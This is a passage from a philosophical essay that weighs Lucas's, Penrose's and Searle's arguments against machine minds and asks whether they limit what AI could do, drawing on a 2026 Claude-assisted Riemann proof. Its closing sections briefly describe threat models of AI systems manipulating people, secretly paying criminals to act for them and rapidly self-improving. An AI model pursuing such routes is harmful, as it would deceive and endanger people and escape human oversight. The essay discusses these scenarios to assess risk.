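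Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He says people drop a contradiction when they notice it and won't assert just anything. This describes people's behavior reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out an undiscovered contradiction in their basic principles. Lucas himself mentions that the ordinary notion of a set turned out to be inconsistent, and mathematicians had used it without concluding that 0 = 1.

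### Benacerraf and Lewis

Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, objected in 1967 that nobody can construct a machine's Gödel sentence without knowing the machine's program, so each of us might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Lucas replies that he could get help from all the world's mathematicians, and from computers that translate the program into a more readable language. He says that if the mind is a machine, it must be possible in principle to know which one.

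Even so, someone could have a program without understanding it. Krajewski imagines a colony of robots evolving on the Moon until one of them, Luke, has exactly the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Engineers could copy out Luke's program and still be unable to tell whether it was consistent. Luke could also use Lucas's argument to conclude that he is superior to Lucas, and would find it as convincing as Lucas does.

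David Lewis's objection of 1969 concerns what he called Lucas arithmetic, the body of truths, including Gödel sentences, that people can produce if Lucas's argument is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis agreed that no Turing machine could output all of it, but saw no reason to think that Lucas could either, since Lucas had not shown that he could tell in general which sentences belong to it. Lucas answered that he needs only one sentence that he can see to be true and the machine cannot prove. One is enough, but for any given truth there is a machine that can prove it. The sentence therefore has to be the Gödel sentence of the very machine that the mechanist identifies with Lucas. Lucas then has to know that this machine is consistent, so his answer to Lewis depends on his answer to Putnam.

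### Penrose's second argument

Penrose first argued for a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but says it does not threaten AI, because people might be running a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers and other critics, calls such an algorithm logically possible but far-fetched, because it would have to handle subtle mathematics that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand. But a general ability that evolved for other purposes could also be computable. Penrose also argues that even if a finished AI were too complicated to understand, people would know the procedures that produced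 it, such as the training of neural networks. That is true, but people can know how a network was trained without knowing that all its mathematical conclusions will be true.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much more interesting and which most reviewers overlooked. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. In simplified form, it runs:

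1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my methods of mathematical proof. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that my methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Adding a true assumption to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
4. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
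6. But I reached it using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both. So F′ can prove it after all.
7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers finds the fault in the second step. Using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, he shows that a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a computer. He assumes that the reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic and logic and is aware of its own beliefs. Gödel's methods yield a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner can work out that if it believed the sentence, it would hold contradictory beliefs. So if it is consistent, it doesn't believe the sentence, and the sentence is true. Because the reasoner is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that the sentence is true.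 It therefore believes the sentence, and so holds contradictory beliefs.

If certainty about one's own soundness causes a contradiction by itself, the contradiction Penrose derives from supposing that I am F is no reason to reject that supposition. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose's defence relies on what he calls unassailable belief. He says that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they could in principle establish beyond challenge. One critic, Drew McDermott, cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which was accepted until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose counts this as a correctable error. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. That is a good reason to trust mathematics, but it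 does not provide the certainty that Chalmers's proof rules out.

Penrose answers that proof by restricting unassailable beliefs to statements that a particular computation never halts. Gödel sentences are of this kind, but Chalmers's sentence about belief is not, so the reasoner need not take a position on it. Penrose describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts every true statement of this kind and nothing else, and he sees no contradiction in its trusting itself.

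The restriction avoids Chalmers's contradiction but weakens the third step of Penrose's argument. Suppose I know only that F's statements about which computations never halt are true. Its statements of the form "if I am F, this computation never halts" might still be false. Adding "I am F" to F could then produce a false conclusion, even if I am F. To rule this out, Penrose must also trust F's statements about himself, which the restriction excludes. Cheng reports that Penrose's argument fails in a formal system that Peter Koellner built with precise rules for truth and knowability. However, logicians have several rival theories of the kind of truth involved and do not agree on which is best.

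### Gödel's own conclusion and Krajewski's theorem

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. No machine can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, so if the mind is equivalent to a sound machine, some of those truths are beyond it. Both possibilities could also be true together. Gödel rejected the second because he had confidence in human reason, but he had no proof.

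Later logicians made Benacerraf's suggestion precise, and the precise version holds. According to Cheng, a standard formal theory of what an ideal mathematician can know is consistent with the mathematician being a machine, and even with the mathematician knowing this. It is inconsistent only with the mathematician knowing which particular machine he or she is.

Krajewski goes further and shows that Lucas's strategy defeats itself. Suppose an opponent of mechanism has a method that takes any consistent machine's program and returns a sentence that the machine does not prove. The sentence need not even be true. The method has to be computable, as Gödel's is, because anyone who starts with a non-computable method has assumed the conclusion. Krajewski then proves that the method's answers, taken together, are inconsistent:

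1. Suppose that the answers are consistent.
2. Since the method is computable, some machine K produces exactly these answers.
3. K is consistent, so the method must answer it with a sentence that K does not produce.
4. But this sentence is one of the method's answers, so K does produce it, which is a contradiction.

No computable method can assert the Gödel sentence of every consistent machine without also asserting the false Gödel sentence of some inconsistent machine. Penrose would assert the Gödel sentences of sound machines only, but by a similar theorem, at least one of the sentences he asserted would be false.

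Krajewski doesn't claim to have shown that the mind is a machine. Lucas can still reply that his method is not computable, and he comes close to doing so. Continuing the game indefinitely requires names for larger and larger infinite numbers, and no algorithm supplies them all. Lucas is confident that people will always be ingenious enough to invent new names. They may be, but if human ingenuity exceeds every algorithm, mechanism is false and Gödel's theorem is not needed to refute it.

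### Why Penrose needs new physics

Penrose takes minds to be part of the physical world, so his argument requires a physical process in the brain that is not computable. Standard quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate it, using random choices to imitate the randomness of measurements.

Penrose looks for the missing non-computable ingredient in quantum collapse, in which a system that was in several states at once (a superposition) takes on a single definite state. He proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so that they collapse by themselves once enough mass is involved. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) call their theory "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR, and hold that these collapses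 result in moments of conscious awareness or choice.

Penrose explains that the selection of a state would be non-computable, not the timing of the collapse. This selection could involve thousands of neurons and adjust many of their connections at once. He admits that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive. Other physicists have proposed very similar collapse theories in which the selection is random.

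### What the experiments have tested

Orch OR remains unconfirmed. The Debrief's *Scientists Investigate Quantum Consciousness But the Brain May Still Defy Physics* (2026) describes a review by Xun Ma and Aoping Wang, who find that quantum theories of consciousness are becoming more experimental but none can yet explain subjective experience. The article also recounts the physicist Max Tegmark's 2000 argument that quantum states in neurons would break down far too quickly to affect thought.

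Hameroff writes on his University of Arizona page that Orch OR would be refuted if experimenters found no quantum effects in microtubules, or found effects that anaesthetics did not dampen. The physical chemist Greg Scholes and colleagues found that energy spread along microtubules about five times further than classical calculations predicted, and that two anaesthetics reduced the distance from 7 to 6 nanometres (New Scientist, 2024). Orch OR passed this test, but the microtubules were in test tubes, not living neurons, and the reduction was small. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that other evidence also points to microtubules as a target of inhaled anaesthetics. Even if he is right, anaesthetics could act on microtubules without consciousness depending on quantum effects there.

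A study reported in Physics World, however, found Orch OR implausible if it relies on the simplest version of gravity-related collapse. The researchers left open whether a more sophisticated version might make the theory more plausible.

None of these experiments tests for non-computability. Finding a quantum effect in microtubules would not show that the brain does anything a computer can't simulate, since ordinary quantum effects are computable. Even proof that gravity causes collapse would leave open whether the outcome is selected randomly or non-computably. Penrose concedes that no experiment could settle this directly. He compares non-computability to determinism, which physicists attributed to the world because Newton's theory was deterministic and had passed other tests. To conclude that collapse is non-computable, they would likewise need a well-tested theory of collapse that turned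 out to be non-computable, and he acknowledges that nobody has found one yet.

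## Whether either objection limits what an AI can do

Even if Searle or Penrose is right about minds, computers might still be able to do everything that would make an AI dangerous. An objection to machine minds limits an AI's capability only if it implies that there is something the machine can't do, and many such objections don't imply this.

### Outputs, algorithms and materials

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious into three levels borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 objections concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Level 2 objections concern the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, and level 3 objections concern the physical structure that runs the algorithm.

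Different algorithms can produce the same output. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while merge sort puts short pieces of a list in order and then combines them, but both produce the same sorted list. Someone might hold that consciousness depends on which algorithm a system uses, or on whether neurons or chips carry it out, without expecting any difference in the output.

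So only a level 1 objection limits behaviour directly. The algorithm can still matter because it affects speed. To sort a million items in random order, bubble sort needs roughly 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If a brain had the only fast method for some task and digital hardware couldn't run it, a digital computer might be too slow to be useful for that task. But anyone who argues this has to show that the slowdown is real.

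Campero and colleagues put the Gödelian argument of Lucas and Penrose at level 1, because its conclusion is that people can recognise truths that no computer can prove. They put Penrose's quantum theory of the brain at level 3. Separating the two makes sense, since ordinary quantum effects are computable. Biological views like Seth's are also at level 3.

They don't assign the Chinese room to any level, because it isn't clear whether Searle is objecting only to programs that follow explicit rules for symbols or to all computation, including neural networks. On either reading, the argument isn't a level 1 objection, since Searle assumes the room's answers are perfect.

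Integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, leads to a similar concession. It holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another, and some of its proponents conclude that digital computers can't be conscious. The theory also holds that a network whose signals only flow forwards isn't conscious, yet such a network can implement any input-output function. Campero and colleagues point out that an unconscious system could therefore do whatever a conscious one does.

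### Chalmers's two replies

In 2010, Chalmers defended his emulation argument against Penrose, Lucas and Dreyfus by arguing that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, engineers might build a device that uses them too. He answered Searle and Block by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world, he wrote, whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

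The definition doesn't show that a machine could produce such outputs. It doesn't need to, because Searle already grants that a computer could match human behaviour.

The reply to Penrose is harder to assess. Chalmers argues separately that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This gives the reply some support, because if evolution produced a useful non-computable process, engineers might too. Chalmers admits an opponent could say that evolution depended on extraordinary luck or used processes that people can't replicate.

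Even if engineers could build such a device, it might lack the advantages that Bengio attributes to digital machines in his Hypothesis 2. He wrote in his 2023 FAQ that computers can exchange trillions of parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, while people exchange a few bits per second through language. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 50,000 years to pass on a trillion parameters of 16 bits each.

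Such a device might also be hard to duplicate, because of Penrose's point about copying quantum states. How much this matters depends on where the device stores what it has learned. Anyone can copy a quantum computer's program, which is an ordinary list of instructions, but not the quantum states it produces while running. If a non-computable device stored what it had learned in ordinary form, engineers could load that into other devices of the same type. They would still have to manufacture each one, whereas a digital AI can spread to computers that already exist. If the device stored what it had learned in quantum states, each new device would have to learn for itself, as people do.

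Chalmers's reply is therefore a better defense of Hypothesis 1 than of Hypothesis 2. It also makes the danger less urgent, because nobody has found a non-computable process that a device could use, and progress in digital AI would be little reason to expect such a device soon.

### The finite output of a human life

Another answer to Penrose is that human behaviour is computable whatever the physics of the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1983 objection by Boyer, who noted that any human mind has a finite output, so a machine could be programmed to reproduce it. Lucas replied that the question is whether a computer "can copy a living me", since he hasn't finished and could still do many different things. He is right that a recording isn't enough. For example, a recording of a chess player's games can't play chess, because it contains no replies to moves that weren't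 made in those games.

But one can extend Boyer's point to everything a person might do. Imagine a table that lists every possible sequence of inputs over a lifetime, with the person's response to each:

1. Assume that the person takes in 10 bits per second.
2. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime's input is about 2.5 × 10^10 bits.
3. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so a complete table needs about 2^(2.5 × 10^10) entries.
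4. This number is finite, and a Turing machine can look up an entry in any finite table.

Everything the person could do in 80 years is therefore computable, even if some process in the brain is not. The senses take in far more than 10 bits per second, but a higher rate only makes the table longer. If some responses are random, the table can list probabilities. The argument assumes that differences in input too small for the body to register do not affect behaviour.

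Lucas could answer that he is talking about what a mind could do if it never died. He thinks some idealisation like this is allowed, and no finite table would cover an immortal mathematician who kept meeting new Gödel sentences. But a dangerous AI would only have to compete with actual people, who have limited time.

The table proves that human behaviour is computable, but not that a computer could feasibly reproduce it. The number of entries has more than seven billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Nobody would know how to fill in the table, but computability only requires that a suitable program exists. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet some finite table gives the right answers for the first million programs, even if nobody can work out what they are.

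Penrose could therefore make a weaker claim, that non-computable physics lets a brain do quickly what no practical computer could do at all. Campero and colleagues list a related objection, that consciousness is computable in principle but would take a digital computer impossibly long. Whether the abilities that matter to Bengio are out of reach in this way depends on what computers turn out to be able to do, and can't be settled by logic alone.

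### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics, the subject on which Lucas and Penrose based their case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

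The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

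Alpöge contributed a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas, both present in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, which he expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

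Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of claims made for AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone, because it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He fairly corrects reports that AI did it unaided. But a human who contributed what Claude did would count as a co-discoverer. The proof refutes the claim that machines cannot do first-rate original mathematics.

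People seem to have played a smaller part in an earlier result. An August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about, lists Claude (2026) as its author. It credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis, which Claude couldn't do at that point.

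In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have not provided this. That may be a good reason for mathematicians to be dissatisfied, but it is no reason to doubt the machine's capability. In other fields, the lack of understanding would offer little protection, since a cyberattack, for example, works whether or not anyone understands it.

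However, the Riemann proof can't refute the Gödelian argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) independently checked the code and found that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof lies within one fixed formal system. Lucas's claim is about a sentence that the system can't prove, so proving more theorems within the system can't test his claim.

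In principle, a program that generated every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually find a proof of this result without any insight, but the universe would not last long enough. Alpöge and Claude showed that a computer can help find such a proof within months, which is evidence about feasibility that the lookup table doesn't provide.

It also counts somewhat against Penrose's broader view that mathematicians succeed through a non-computable ability to understand. Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding, but Alpöge himself says that Claude supplied some of the most surprising ideas.

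### Consciousness as a condition of dangerous abilities

Bengio's opponents have a stronger case if they combine a claim about consciousness with a claim about capability:

1. Some ability that an AI would need in order to cause a catastrophe requires consciousness.
2. Digital computers cannot be conscious.
3. Therefore no digital computer can have that ability.

If digital computers lack consciousness and some abilities require it, then digital computers lack those abilities. But the two premises are hard to hold together. Searle accepts the first, yet he also grants that a digital computer could duplicate all of a person's outward behaviour, which would mean that no ability that shows in behaviour requires consciousness. Integrated information theory has the same consequence. To keep both premises, an opponent has to say that consciousness affects behaviour in a way that digital computers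 can't reproduce, at least in practice. This is much closer to Penrose's position than to Searle's.

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, considers a scenario in which consciousness is necessary for advanced abilities, which he calls "conscious supremacy". He takes the term from Ken Mogi, who suggested that some tasks might be radically easier for conscious beings, much as some are for quantum computers. VanRullen's candidates include forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking, general reasoning, and cognition grounded in a body's interaction with the world. If any of these depends on consciousness, he expects that scaling up current models will eventually stop improving AI.

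VanRullen assumes throughout that machine consciousness is possible, and he doesn't conclude that such a limit would make AI safe. He expects that companies facing it would build consciousness into their systems, whether or not they meant to, and the most dangerous machines would then be conscious. To use the scenario against Bengio, an opponent therefore has to add the premise that digital computers can't be conscious, which VanRullen rejects for the purposes of his discussion. He also treats conscious supremacy only as a possible exception to his main view, that an AI's danger depends on its intelligence, not its consciousness.

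The Riemann proof is a problem for anyone who thinks reasoning requires consciousness. Either reasoning at that level doesn't require consciousness, or Claude is conscious, in which case a digital computer can be conscious. Both possibilities undermine the case against Bengio. An opponent could still choose another ability, such as skilled action in the physical world, but would have to show that it requires consciousness.

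A lack of consciousness might even make an AI more dangerous. VanRullen discusses the idea that a conscious AI might be less inclined to hurt people, because empathy requires consciousness. He doesn't claim that it would be, and he mentions the possible objection that conscious humans have caused most existential threats so far. But if empathy does require consciousness, anyone who is sure that computers can't be conscious should not expect empathy to restrain an AI.

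### Bengio's and Russell's replies

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replied to people who dismiss the danger of AI because they think it will never be conscious. He wrote that it isn't clear that human-level AI or superintelligence needs consciousness, and that the systems' "capabilities and intentions" will matter most. Searle would deny that a computer has intentions, but Bengio's point needs only goals that guide behaviour, like Häggström's z-desires.

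The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point with an example that VanRullen quotes. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy humanity. Russell says that learning the program will also create a form of consciousness "makes absolutely no difference" to your prediction. He is right, but he starts with a program already known to be capable of destroying humanity, so he doesn't answer someone who thinks only a conscious program could do that. Bengio comes closer to an answer by questioning whether consciousness is necessary, although he doesn't prove that it isn't.

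### Danger from partial abilities

Bengio's earlier point that an AI needn't beat people at everything is a better answer. In his 2024 post, he argues that matching the best human researchers in AI would be enough. A single trained system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies that work without a break, and they might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months.

Chalmers makes a similar point in more general terms. His argument for an intelligence explosion requires only an ability, such as programming, that grows as systems use it to build better systems, and whose growth also improves other important abilities. The argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. He warns that some abilities might not improve in this way.

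Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Programs and training methods are often easy to test, but strategy and persuasion are harder because no proof checker can immediately determine whether a plan will succeed.

Some of the dangers in Bengio's 2023 FAQ don't depend on rapid self-improvement. An AI that was good with language but had no robots could manipulate people or pay them to act for it. He suggests that organised criminals might carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that an AI was paying them.

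If partial abilities can be enough to cause a catastrophe, an opponent has to show that every route to one, whether through AI research, hacking or the manipulation of people, depends on an ability that digital computers lack. Showing that some human ability requires consciousness is not enough. Lucas's argument does not meet this requirement. He claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any proposed machine, and none of these routes obviously requires an AI to recognise its own Gödel sentence.

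Self-improvement might not remove every limit. If some ability is beyond digital computers, an AI can't acquire it by writing better software for them. It would have to design a different kind of hardware, which Chalmers's reply to Penrose allows for. But the abilities it already had might be enough to make it dangerous long before that.
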